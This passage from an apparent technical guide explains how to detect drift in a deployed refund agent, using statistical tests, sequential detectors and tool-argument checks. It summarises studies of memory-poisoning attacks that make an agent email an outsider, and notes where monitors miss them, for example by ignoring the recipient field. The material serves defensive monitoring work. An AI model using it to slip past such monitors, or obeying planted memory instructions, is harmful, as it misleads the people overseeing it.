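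A shift in the mix of requests can also hide a real change in behaviour. If damaged items fell to 40% of requests and late parcels rose to 30%, the overall refund rate would drop to 0.57 if the agent kept the trial's rate for each type. But if the agent also became more generous with every type, paying 1.00, 0.70 and 0.13 refunds per session, the overall rate would be 0.65, the same as in the trial. The shop can find the change by applying the new rates to the trial's mix of requests, which gives 0.74, clearly above 0.65.

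In week nine, the agent averaged one refund per session. No mix of the three request types could produce that figure at the trial rates in the table, since even a week of only damaged-item requests would average 0.90. So either the rate has changed within at least one type, or customers have begun to make a new type of request. The agent may still be behaving as it did before. If customers now tend to return three damaged items at once, they will need more refunds per session, and the label "damaged item" is too coarse to show this. Finer labels would help, but they leave fewer sessions in each group. A type that makes up 1% of requests has only 20 sessions a week.

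A separate classifier should assign the labels. If the agent labelled its own tasks, an update to the model could change the labels and make the task mix appear to shift.

Williams and colleagues separated these two influences in their forecasts for GPT-5.4 by replaying the model on conversations from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users. The difference in conversations alone would have caused errors of at most about 2.5 times. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. However, successive versions of ChatGPT had broadly similar users, and a shop that opens its agent to a new country could see a much larger effect from the change in users.

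### What an update does to the reference

After an update to the model, the prompt or a tool, the old reference describes an agent that the shop no longer runs. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the benefits of a deployed system against its costs and risks, propose a simple measure of how much has changed between version *t* and version *t* + 1:

D(t, t+1) = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

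Here *x* is a request drawn from the deployment distribution, and *g* is the type of outcome a version produces for it, such as answering, declining, escalating or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome for the same request. The developer estimates D on a fixed set of stored requests.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 stored requests through both versions, using copies of its tools that move no money, and the outcomes differ for 80 of them. D is then 8%. If 40 of those requests changed from refund to refusal and 40 changed the other way, the total number of refunds would stay the same, so comparing totals would miss the differences that D counts.

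The shop can use a value above zero to identify which requests to inspect, but as Abbas and colleagues note, such a value is not itself a failure, since the new version may have corrected old mistakes. The measure cannot detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version would refund $45 and the new one $450, both count as refunds and D does not change, so the shop has to compare the amounts separately. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it does not show what values are typical for real agents.

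Some disagreement would occur even without an update. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes how identical prompts produce varying outputs when nothing has changed, and argues that nobody can tell a real effect from noise without a baseline for this variation. So the shop should run the old version twice on the same 1,000 requests. If the two runs differ on 60 of them, most of the 80 disagreements between versions may be due to chance.

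A small trial by Chishti and colleagues shows how easily ordinary variation can be confused with a change by the provider. They gave 25 coding prompts to several Claude models, three to five times each. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The provider may have silently changed something, as they suggest, but the difference could also be ordinary variation, because they found that repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

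Chishti and colleagues propose gates for updates in general. The organisation groups its tests by the kind of risk they address and sets a standard for each group. An update that falls short in any group must go to review before adoption, even if the average has improved. A shop that rents its model cannot hold back a silent update by the provider, but it can run the same stored requests every day and look for a jump in D.

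Once a version has passed, the shop needs new reference data for it. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* recommends refreshing the reference set whenever the prompts, the tools or the underlying model change. For the refund agent, the shop could run another limited release, after which the owner would approve and freeze the new figures. A new tool needs particular attention because the old records contain no calls to it, and some detectors handle unseen tools badly.

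Frequent re-approval can hide gradual drift, just as a rolling reference does. If each of ten updates raises the amount refunded per session by 5%, the total increase is 63%, but an owner who compares each version only with the previous one will see just 5% each time. The owner should therefore also compare every new version with the original approval. Rao and colleagues list what should trigger a fresh evaluation as an open question. For the refund agent, a reasonable minimum would be to re-evaluate whenever any version field in the log changes.

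### Gaps in drift detection and logging

Rao and colleagues based their NIST report on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It is therefore evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. They identify a gap in how baselines are set for a system's performance. Workshop participants also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The report treats detecting drift as an unsolved problem, partly because the correct answers needed to check a live system often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. The refund shop has the same problem, since it may learn that a refund was wrong only when an auditor looks at it weeks later.

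Logging is difficult when a system's parts run in different places. The shop's payment provider, email service and order database each keep their own records. Unless they all store the same session number, somebody has to match the records by time and amount, and two $45 refunds in the same minute may be impossible to tell apart. Logging is harder still with several agents, because communication delays prevent anyone from recording all their states at the same instant. Participants also worried about privacy, since detailed logs can contain personal data. The shop can reduce the privacy risk by recording a user group instead of a name, though it will still need the order number to trace a bad refund.

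Logs can also miss whole sessions. In October 2026, CNA reported that outside reviewers had found that some internal agent traffic at OpenAI had gone unmonitored (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*). If the missing sessions differ from the rest, for example because the agent crashed halfway through them, the reference will be wrong, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. The shop can check for missing sessions by comparing its log with an independent count. If the payment provider processed 2,000 of the agent's refunds in a week and the log contains 1,900, then 100 refunds came from unmonitored sessions.

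## Statistical comparison with the approved distribution

The shop can compare a complete log from the trial with one from live use. A distance measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the trial, while a statistical test estimates how easily chance could have moved it that far. In week nine, the behaviour moved only a small distance, but the test found that chance was very unlikely to explain the change.

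### Seven ways to measure a difference

In the formulas below, *q* is a tool's share of calls in the trial, *p* is its share in week nine, *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and *n* is the number of calls in week nine. Σ is the sum over the five tools, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Formula | Suits | Week nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ abs(p − q) | Explaining the size of a change in categories | 0.09 |
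| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m) | Categories that may appear or vanish | 0.0077 |
| Population stability index | Σ (p − q) ln(p/q) | Categories that all occur often | 0.062 |
| Chi-squared | n Σ (p − q)²/q | Testing whether chance explains a change in categories | 645 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Largest gap between the two cumulative distributions | Ordered values, such as refund amounts | Unsuitable for tool names |
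| Maximum mean discrepancy (squared) | E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y) | Text and other complex data | Needs the session texts |
| Classifier | Accuracy at telling trial from live data | Whole sessions | At best 54.5% from one call |

Total variation is the easiest to explain. The five shares moved by 2, 7, 7, 2 and 0 percentage points, which add up to 18, and half of that is 9. The shop would have to switch 9% of week nine's calls to other tools to get back to the trial's shares. Banks face a similar problem when they check whether loan applicants still resemble the customers behind a credit-scoring model, and *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods they use. One suggestion is to report the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 minus the total variation, because managers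 can understand it without knowing any statistics. Week nine's overlap with the trial is 91%.

Banks usually use the population stability index. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a threshold of 0.25 for a substantial change, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets it at 0.2. The index for week nine is 0.062, and refunds and policy reads contribute 95% of it.

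The index becomes infinite if a tool appears in one period and not in the other. If the shop looked only at a request type with 20 sessions a week, or 100 calls, and the agent asked a human in 1% of calls, about 37% of weeks would contain no such call and the index would be infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each period with the average of both, so it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), this bound makes the divergence less sensitive to shifts. For small changes, the two measures differ mostly in scale, since the divergence is about one eighth of the index, as it is in week nine.

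The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic requires values with a natural order. If 70% of refunds in the trial were for $50 or less, but only 62% of those in week nine were, the statistic would be at least 0.08. It could reveal such a change even if the mean refund stayed at $45.

Maximum mean discrepancy can compare texts, such as the agent's emails, once a model has turned each text into a list of numbers. It uses a chosen function *k* to score how similar two texts are. The formula adds the average similarity within the trial's texts (*x* and *x′*) to the average within the live texts (*y* and *y′*), then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is close to zero if the sets are alike, or if they differ in ways that barely affect *k*'s scores.

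A classifier can learn which differences to look for, without the shop specifying them in advance. The shop takes equal numbers of trial and live sessions, trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two periods apart, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2, so a classifier that sees only a single tool call, from either week nine or the trial, can be right at most 54.5% of the time. The limit would be higher for whole sessions, partly because they include the order of calls, which tool shares leave out.

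### Small and certain at the same time

Chi-squared is the only measure in the table whose formula contains the number of calls. With five shares that must add up to 100%, it has 4 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would push it above 9.5 only 5% of the time. At 645, chance is not a serious explanation for week nine. (This treats the trial's shares as exact. Allowing for sampling error in the trial lowers the figure to about 577.)

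If week nine had contained only 100 calls with the same shares, chi-squared would have been 6.4, a value exceeded by chance about one time in six. The stability index would still have been 0.062. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) connects the two measures. For two samples of *n* observations each, a stability index is statistically significant once it exceeds 2/*n* times the critical value of chi-squared. With samples of 10,000 and 100,000 calls, the multiplier is 1/10,000 + 1/100,000 instead of 2/*n*, so any index above about 0.001 is significant, far below the customary threshold of 0.1.

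With a large enough sample, even trivial changes are statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a 0.15% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, but few bankers would consider the customer base unstable.

Distances have a different weakness in that they vary from sample to sample. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a simulated change produced an average stability index of 0.256, just over the 0.25 threshold. The index fell below the threshold in 27.5% of the simulated samples, although the underlying change was the same in all of them.

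The size of a change and the certainty that it occurred don't show whether it matters. If the agent had kept refunds at 13% of calls but replaced order lookups with emails in 9% of all calls, total variation would again be 0.09, the stability index 0.060 and chi-squared about 700, but the shop would have paid out no extra money. In fact, the agent paid 700 more refunds in week nine than expected from the trial's rate, which cost $31,500.

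One measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review suits the shop better. It compares the largest relative change in any share with a limit that the owner sets according to how much is at stake. The refund share rose by 54%, so a limit of 25% would have triggered an alert. The measure is too sensitive to rare categories, but its limit depends on the shop's possible losses rather than a convention from lending.

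### Calls in the same session

The chi-squared test treats week nine's 10,000 calls as independent, but they come from only 2,000 sessions. A customer who returns three damaged items may cause three refunds, and such clusters can make the number of refunds vary more from week to week than it would if calls were independent. Dependence can also make a count vary less, as it does for order lookups if nearly every session begins with one.

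The shop can allow for both effects by resampling whole sessions:

1. Draw 2,000 sessions at random from the trial's 20,000, putting each one back after drawing it, and keep all five calls of every session drawn.
2. Calculate the total variation between this artificial week and the full trial.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, which shows how large a distance chance produces when the agent has not changed.
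4. Count how many of the artificial weeks are at least as far from the trial as week nine.

If 30 of the 10,000 artificial weeks were that far away, the probability of such a distance occurring by chance would be about 0.3%. Du Pisanie and colleagues use almost the same procedure for bank customers, except that they draw individual observations. The method works for any distance in the table, so the shop does not need a separate formula for each.

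If the calls in week nine were independent, chance alone would produce an average total variation of about 0.007. The correction cannot change the conclusion for that week. In the worst case, where all five calls in a session always go to the same tool, chi-squared would overstate the evidence by a factor of five. Dividing 645 by five gives 129, still far above 9.5. A weekly value of 20, however, would drop to 4, which is below 9.5 and would no longer be evidence of a difference from the approved distribution.

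Sessions can also depend on one another. A fraudster may open fifty of them, or a courier may damage a whole van of parcels on one day. The shop should then resample customers or days rather than individual sessions. A week has only seven days to resample, so the shop would need several weeks of data to reach a firm conclusion when resampling by day.

### The cost of checking repeatedly

If the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, a weekly test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks on average. Over 52 independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6.

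Retesting after every observation produces even more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines how to detect changes in the way a language model scores other systems' answers. In runs where nothing had changed, a standard test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window after each new score, raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. A method designed for continuous checking raised a false alarm in 3% of such runs on the first dataset.

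Stricter thresholds at each check would also limit false alarms, but Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that such thresholds delay the detection of real changes. The thresholds don't account for the similarity between successive checks, each of which reuses nearly all the data from the one before.

CUSUM charts, named after the cumulative sum, are an older solution. A chart of this kind keeps a running total of the evidence that the agent has changed:

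C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1)) + ln(probability of the new observation after a change / its probability before)

Observations that are more likely after a change raise the total, and the others lower it. A negative total restarts from zero, so months of normal behaviour do not cancel out a new problem. The owner chooses an alarm threshold that makes false alarms suitably rare. The classic version requires the probabilities of the observations before and after the change, and the shop doesn't know them. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) removes this requirement and still guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms.

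Their method builds on e-processes. An e-process is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the agent has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it has not. If the gambler starts with $1 and nothing has changed, the chance of ever holding $20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the shop checks, so it can check after every session and stop at any time.

A conformal martingale applies the same idea to the strangeness of each session. The shop gives every session a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar trial sessions, and calculates the fraction of reference sessions that score higher. If nothing has changed, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that it will be small. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one simple bet that multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.48 when the fraction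 is 0.02 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9. The wealth grows only if strange sessions keep arriving.

### One detector, step by step

Suppose the shop wants to know as soon as the share of refunds that come directly after a policy read falls below its 90% threshold. The example below uses a Shiryaev-Roberts detector, a close relative of CUSUM. For simplicity, it covers only sessions with one refund.

1. Start with a total *M* of zero.
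2. After each session, set *x* to 1 if the agent paid without reading the policy in the preceding call, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Calculate the multiplier 1 + 0.5 × (*x* − 0.10). This is 1.45 for a missed read and 0.95 for the rest.
4. Add 1 to *M*, then multiply by the multiplier to get the new *M*.
5. Raise an alarm if *M* has reached 100,000. Otherwise, wait for the next session.

| Session | Policy read before refund? | Multiplier | *M* afterwards |
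|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 3 | No | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| 4 | No | 1.45 | 7.45 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.95 | 8.03 |

The 1 in step 4 is a new $1 stake for the gambler. If the agent misses 10% of reads, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.45 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. After *t* sessions the gambler has staked *t* dollars and holds at most *t* dollars on average. False alarms therefore come at least 100,000 sessions apart on average, or about 77 weeks at the trial's rate of 1,300 refunds a week. At the trial's miss rate of 5%, the bets lose money on average and false alarms are rarer.

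At week nine's miss rate of 35%, the detector would raise an alarm after fewer than 125 sessions on average, less than half a day of refunds. At 15% it would take up to 1,000 sessions. At 12% the bets are too large, so the total tends to shrink and the detector might take a very long time to raise an alarm. Smaller bets would detect that change sooner. The shop can run several detectors with different bets and average their totals, which Shin and colleagues show preserves the guarantee.

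Repeated stakes are much better than a single stake at catching a change that comes late. A gambler who staked only $1 on the first day, and made the same bets, would have lost almost all of it over eight ordinary weeks. It would then take about 3,200 sessions at the 35% rate just to get back to $1. The drawback is that repeated stakes limit only how often false alarms occur, while a single stake limits the chance of ever raising one.

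The guarantee requires the next session to have at most a 10% chance of a miss, whatever has happened so far, though sessions need not be independent. Two refunds in one session can break the 10% condition, because an agent that has just skipped the policy may well skip it again. So for sessions with several refunds, the shop should set *x* to the share of missed reads and update *M* once.

This detector looks only for missed policy reads. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier to tell recent data from older data, and place bets based on what it has learned. The classifier can change after every observation, provided it is never trained on the reference examples of normal data, or on the next observation before the bet is placed. In their experiments, 30 reference examples were enough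 to control false alarms, although the mathematical guarantee holds only as their number grows very large.

Their tests included notes written by an AI scribe for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. The adaptive detectors detected the update sooner than detectors with a fixed target. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what had changed, and found that doctors were less likely to restructure notes or delete irrelevant material after the update, so the change was an improvement.

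### Many indicators at once

The shop cannot avoid this problem by pooling everything into one figure. Li found that pooled monitoring never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, while separate detectors for each topic did. But if the shop tracks five tools across eight request types, it has 40 indicators. Testing each at the 5% level produces two false alarms a week on average.

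A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of indicators. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 10%, the shop would test each of its 40 indicators at 0.25%. The same correction works for betting methods. Li tracks 30 combinations of topic and score with an overall limit of 10%, so the alarm goes off only when a gambler's wealth reaches 300 in one of them.

False discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of flagged indicators that are false alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the indicators by p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance), from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest p-value with 10%/40, the next with twice that, and so on, then finds the last one within its limit. The shop flags the indicator with that p-value and all those before it.

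| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0125 | No |

The remaining 35 p-values in this example are larger and also miss their limits. Bonferroni would have flagged only the top two.

The procedure assumes that the indicators are independent or tend to move together. Tool shares violate this assumption because a rise in one forces others down. A safe correction for 40 indicators divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40, which is about 4.3. The procedure also covers only one round of testing. If it were run every week at the 10% level, it would still flag something in about five weeks a year, even if nothing had changed.

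False discovery control works well for a list of things to investigate, where one wasted inquiry in ten is acceptable, but it is less suitable for an alert that automatically restricts the agent. An indicator such as refunds to the wrong account should have its own test and error limit, so that adding 39 less important indicators does not make its alert harder to trigger.

### Any change or a harmful one

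All the methods so far detect any kind of change, as in the AI scribe example. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed testing for harm directly. Their test uses a loss, a number for how bad an outcome is, such as 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a correct one. It raises an alarm only if the average loss in live use exceeds the earlier average by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The method first calculates an upper bound on the average loss before release. After each live case with a known outcome, it updates a lower bound on the average live loss. This lower bound stays valid no matter how often it is checked. The method raises an alarm when the live lower bound exceeds the pre-release upper bound plus the tolerance. The owner can also replace the pre-release average with a fixed limit, such as the refund shop's 1.3%.

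In an experiment by Podkopaev and Ramdas, how serious a distortion looked to a human was a poor guide to how much it reduced a classifier's accuracy. They distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digit within the image looked the least serious, but it was the only distortion that consistently reduced accuracy.

A test for harm needs labels, meaning the correct answers, because the tool log does not show whether the shop owed a refund. When errors are rare, the test needs many labels. Even with the best possible bets, a test with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm would need roughly 1,800 audited refunds to distinguish week nine's estimated error rate of 2% from the 1.3% limit, which would take nine weeks at 200 audits a week. The change in policy reads shows up in half a day, so it is worth monitoring even though it does not prove harm.

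WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to detect harmful changes faster. It adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the changes are too extreme to adjust to or when the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed. On three datasets, its conformal martingales needed between 116 and 190 observations to detect a changed relationship, compared with 537 to 803 for the comparable test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. With a looser limit on false alarms, the gap was much smaller, and the two methods tied on one dataset.

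WATCH still needs labels, and it does not measure a rise in loss. It assumes that a changed relationship is generally harmful, which will sometimes be wrong. Early versions of the paper also omitted an assumption from a central theorem. The paper reports that the correction does not affect the experiments.

Other work tries to reduce the need for labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests for a harmful rise in error using only the inputs. Such a method must estimate errors it cannot observe, so it may miss new kinds of mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that combine a few true labels with many model predictions. For the refund shop, staff would audit a sample and a model would estimate the labels for the rest.

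If a language model judge supplies the labels, its behaviour may change. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly re-score 200 fixed items that humans have already labelled. Changes in the product cannot affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with a different model version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other.

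An alarm about harm does not identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can drift in a language model system besides users' requests, including the model, its tools and its refusal policy.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes combining twelve measures into a single score, the Agent Stability Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a group of cooperating agents keeps to its early behaviour. The measures fall into four weighted groups: consistency of responses (30%), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%), and "behavioral boundaries" (20%), which include new kinds of error and how often humans intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the reference. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions.

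Rath reports that drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. All the results come from 847 simulated workflows, but the limitations section obscures this by describing the data as derived from enterprise applications in financial services, with observation windows of up to 18 months. The reported p-values, which are below 0.001, come from comparisons between simulated systems, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and provide no evidence of how often real agents drift.

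The paper does not always discuss its own index carefully either. It describes behavioural boundaries as declining fastest, at 46%, and response consistency as the most resilient, at 45%, although the two figures differ by only one percentage point.

The weights create a more serious problem, because an agent could use entirely different tools, in a different order and with different arguments, without setting off the alarm. The measures of tool choice, tool order and tool arguments each make up one twelfth of the index. If an agent's choice of tools became as unstable as the scale allows and everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.92. If all three tool measures fell to zero, it would be exactly 0.75, which is still not below the alarm line.

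Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the index, as they can in the shop's refund totals. A quarter of the index would measure the refund agent's coordination with other agents, but there are no other agents. The shop would learn more by setting a separate threshold for each relevant measure and correcting for the number of tests.

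## Tool arguments and their effects

Tool shares count a $5 refund and a $500 refund as the same event. Every share can therefore stay at its trial level while the agent pays the wrong amounts to the wrong people. To notice this, the shop has to check each call's arguments and what the call changes.

### The same calls with a different recipient

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested how well a detector works without seeing tool arguments. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false instruction into an agent's long-term memory, and the agent acts on it in a later session. In this study, the agent retrieved the instruction and emailed an outsider. Leong trained a classifier on the names, order and number of the tool calls in each session, and it missed 31 of 1,919 successful attacks.

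Leong then ran the classifier on sessions that contained no attack. Thirteen models each had to email a team a status update, with zero, one, three or five harmless facts, such as meeting times, in memory. Half of the sessions required the agent to check its memory first, and the other half left this optional. Each model ran 40 sessions for each of the eight combinations, for a total of 4,160. The classifier flagged 1,713 of them, a false-positive rate of 41.2%. It flagged every session in which the agent retrieved a fact before sending an email, and no others. Harmful and harmless sessions contained the same operations and differed only in the recipient's address, which the classifier never received.

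The 41.2% false-alarm rate depends heavily on the mix of sessions. A quarter of the sessions had no stored facts to retrieve and produced no false alarms, and the rate among the rest was 55%. The rate was 0% for GPT-4.1, which sent its emails without retrieving anything. It was between 76% and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, which usually looked up the facts first. Most owners would want an agent to look things up before it acts, so this detector is least useful for the agents that behave well in this respect. Whether a model looks things up first also depends on its memory tool. When Leong gave GPT-4.1 a tool that searches by meaning instead of by exact key, the model searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions.

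One obvious remedy, checking whether the recipient is outside the organisation, also flags ordinary emails. Leong gave two models 200 ordinary tasks that involved writing to a client, vendor or auditor, and the agents completed 129 of these emails. A rule against external recipients flags all 129 by definition. A narrower rule, which flags an external email only if the agent retrieved something from memory first, still flagged 58 of them, or 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended this narrower rule, but Leong withdrew the recommendation.

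The rule fails because it ignores the task. An email to an auditor is a leak unless the task concerns that auditor. A better check would compare the address with the one on file for the client named in the request, though Leong did not test this.

### A model for each kind of argument

The shop should first separate invalid calls from unusual ones. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that rejects any call unless it names a registered tool and its arguments match those the tool declares. A refund call with an invented "bonus" field would fail. The shop should count these failures but keep them out of its models of normal arguments, because such a call is invalid however often it appears in trial data.

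Published benchmarks give little idea of how often a model gets a particular field wrong. According to *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), some benchmarks give each call a single score that includes its arguments, while *τ-bench* reveals a wrong value only through the final outcome of the task. The shop therefore has to learn what is normal from its own trial, and it needs different records for different kinds of argument.

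| Kind of argument | Example | What to keep from the trial | What to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $45 | Quantiles in dollars and as a share of the order's price | A value above a high quantile |
| Category | Refund to original card | Share of each option | A rare or new option |
| Path or domain | A file's location, a website | Frequency at each level, such as the folder and the file | A location that is new at a high level |
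| Free text | Email to the customer | Numerical summary of the text, plus any amounts and links in it | Text unlike any in the trial, or a detail that contradicts the order |

The shop should keep all of these records separately for each type of task. For a category, the score for a value can be its surprise:

surprise = −ln P(value | tool, task type)

An option the agent chose in 1% of similar cases scores 4.6, and one it chose in 0.1% scores 6.9. To score an amount, the shop can use the probability of a value at least as large.

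Suppose that 4% of all the trial's refunds were above $120, so a $120 refund would not stand out. Suppose also that the trial's 400 refunds for late parcels only returned the delivery fee and never exceeded $20. A $120 refund for a late parcel would then be far larger than any in the trial. The order's price matters too, since a $120 refund that may be right for a coat cannot be right for a $30 shirt.

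The largest 1% of the late-parcel refunds is only four refunds, so the shop can't tell precisely where that 1% begins. When a task type has very few examples, the shop should use a broader group instead. It should also keep one limit that applies to every task, because customers influence the task label. If a fraudster writes that an item arrived damaged, the shop compares the refund with damaged-item refunds, which are larger.

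Exact matching of paths and domains produces too many alerts, because a coding agent will open thousands of files that it never opened in its trial. If the trial stayed within one project folder, a new file in that folder is unremarkable, while a file from the folder that holds the company's passwords departs from the trial much higher in the folder tree. The monitor has to resolve each path to its final location before comparing it, because a path that starts in the project folder can lead out of it. For websites, the monitor should compare the registered domain, since its owner can put any familiar name in front of it.

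Free text is the hardest argument to check. The shop can use a model to turn each email into a list of numbers, then measure how far a new email is from the nearest trial emails about the same type of request. This works for detecting a change of subject or tone, but it is poor at detecting one wrong digit because the rest of the email is unchanged. The shop should therefore also extract amounts, links and account numbers and check them against the order.

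Each field of a tool call also has to be checked separately. Leong first counted an attack as successful if the attacker's address appeared anywhere in the email call, including the body, even though an address in the body does not cause anyone to receive the email. After Leong restricted the search to the recipient field, the measured success rate against GPT-5.1 fell from 98.3% to 62.5%.

### New values and odd combinations

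A value that never occurred in the trial may still be unsurprising. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, gives the probability that the next value will be new:

P(new value) ≈ number of values seen exactly once / number of observations

The trial contained 15,000 emails. If 300 email domains appeared exactly once among the recipients, the chance that the next email goes to an unseen domain is about 2%. Week nine's 1,700 emails should therefore include about 34 to domains absent from the trial. Flagging each one would waste the staff's time, but 150 in a week would be a real departure from the trial behaviour.

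Payment methods need different treatment because there are only a few. If none of them appeared exactly once in the trial, the estimated chance that a refund uses a new method is zero. That is too low, and the upper bound for events that never occurred, 3 in 13,000 refunds, is safer. At that rate, a single refund by a new method is worth checking.

Two argument values can each be common but rarely occur together. Suppose that 10% of the trial's refunds went to gift cards and 7% were above $100. If the two were unrelated, about 91 of the 13,000 refunds would have been gift-card refunds above $100. Suppose there were only two, because customers rarely buy expensive goods with gift cards. A model that scores each argument separately would miss how unusual a $150 gift-card refund is, because neither the amount nor the refund method is unusual on its own.

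At the trial's rate, week nine's 2,000 refunds should include 0.3 of these on average. That rate comes from only two cases, so the shop should allow for a higher one. The 95% upper bound is about 6.3 in 13,000, and even at that rate, five or more would occur in only 0.3% of weeks. However, ten fields form 45 pairs, each with many possible combinations of values, so the shop should choose a few pairs in advance, based on how money could go missing, and correct for the number of tests as it would for any other set of indicators.

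### How much the content adds

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much detection improves when detectors read the arguments and responses of each tool call. The main dataset contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The attacks altered the arguments, the tools' responses or both. Zavrak scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

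A neural network scored 0.640 using only metadata (the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments). A hash is a code calculated from the exact text, so it can show that two sets of arguments are identical but not that they are similar. The hash of a $45 refund is no closer to that of a $46 refund than to that of a $450 refund. The same type of network scored 0.917 when it received numerical summaries of the arguments and responses instead. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975 on the same summaries, with a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%.

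These scores come from tasks that the detector had not seen in training. Many studies instead split their sessions at random, so sessions on the same task end up in both the training and the test data. When Zavrak did this, the score on metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898, and in a second comparison, on content, it rose from 0.891 to 0.992. Because different tasks use different tools, a detector can learn which tasks in the dataset tend to come with attacks, but this doesn't help it on a new task. A shop that buys a detector should ask how the seller split the data.

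The summaries covered responses as well as arguments, so the gain from content cannot be attributed to the arguments alone. The network detected 87% of cases in which an attack changed both, but only 21 of 57 (37%) in which it changed just the arguments. According to Zavrak, this is because replacing one file path or identifier barely changes the summary of the whole text. This is a good reason to check important fields individually.

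All the attacked sessions came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detector may have partly relied on recognising that model's style. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784. The method also learned from thousands of labelled attacks, which a shop that has just finished a trial with no attacks would not have.

### Stored preferences that change arguments

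An agent can choose the wrong tool arguments even without an attacker. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that remember personal details about their users. In one example, an agent remembers that a user skims novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent chooses the right tool but sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive", although both values are permitted.

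The benchmark contains 105 scenarios from seven professional fields, including healthcare and finance. Each scenario specifies the parameters that matter for safety or performance and which values would be worse. Dabas and colleagues ran every scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They measured the share of these parameters for which the agent chose a worse value than it did without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with trait-revealing ones.

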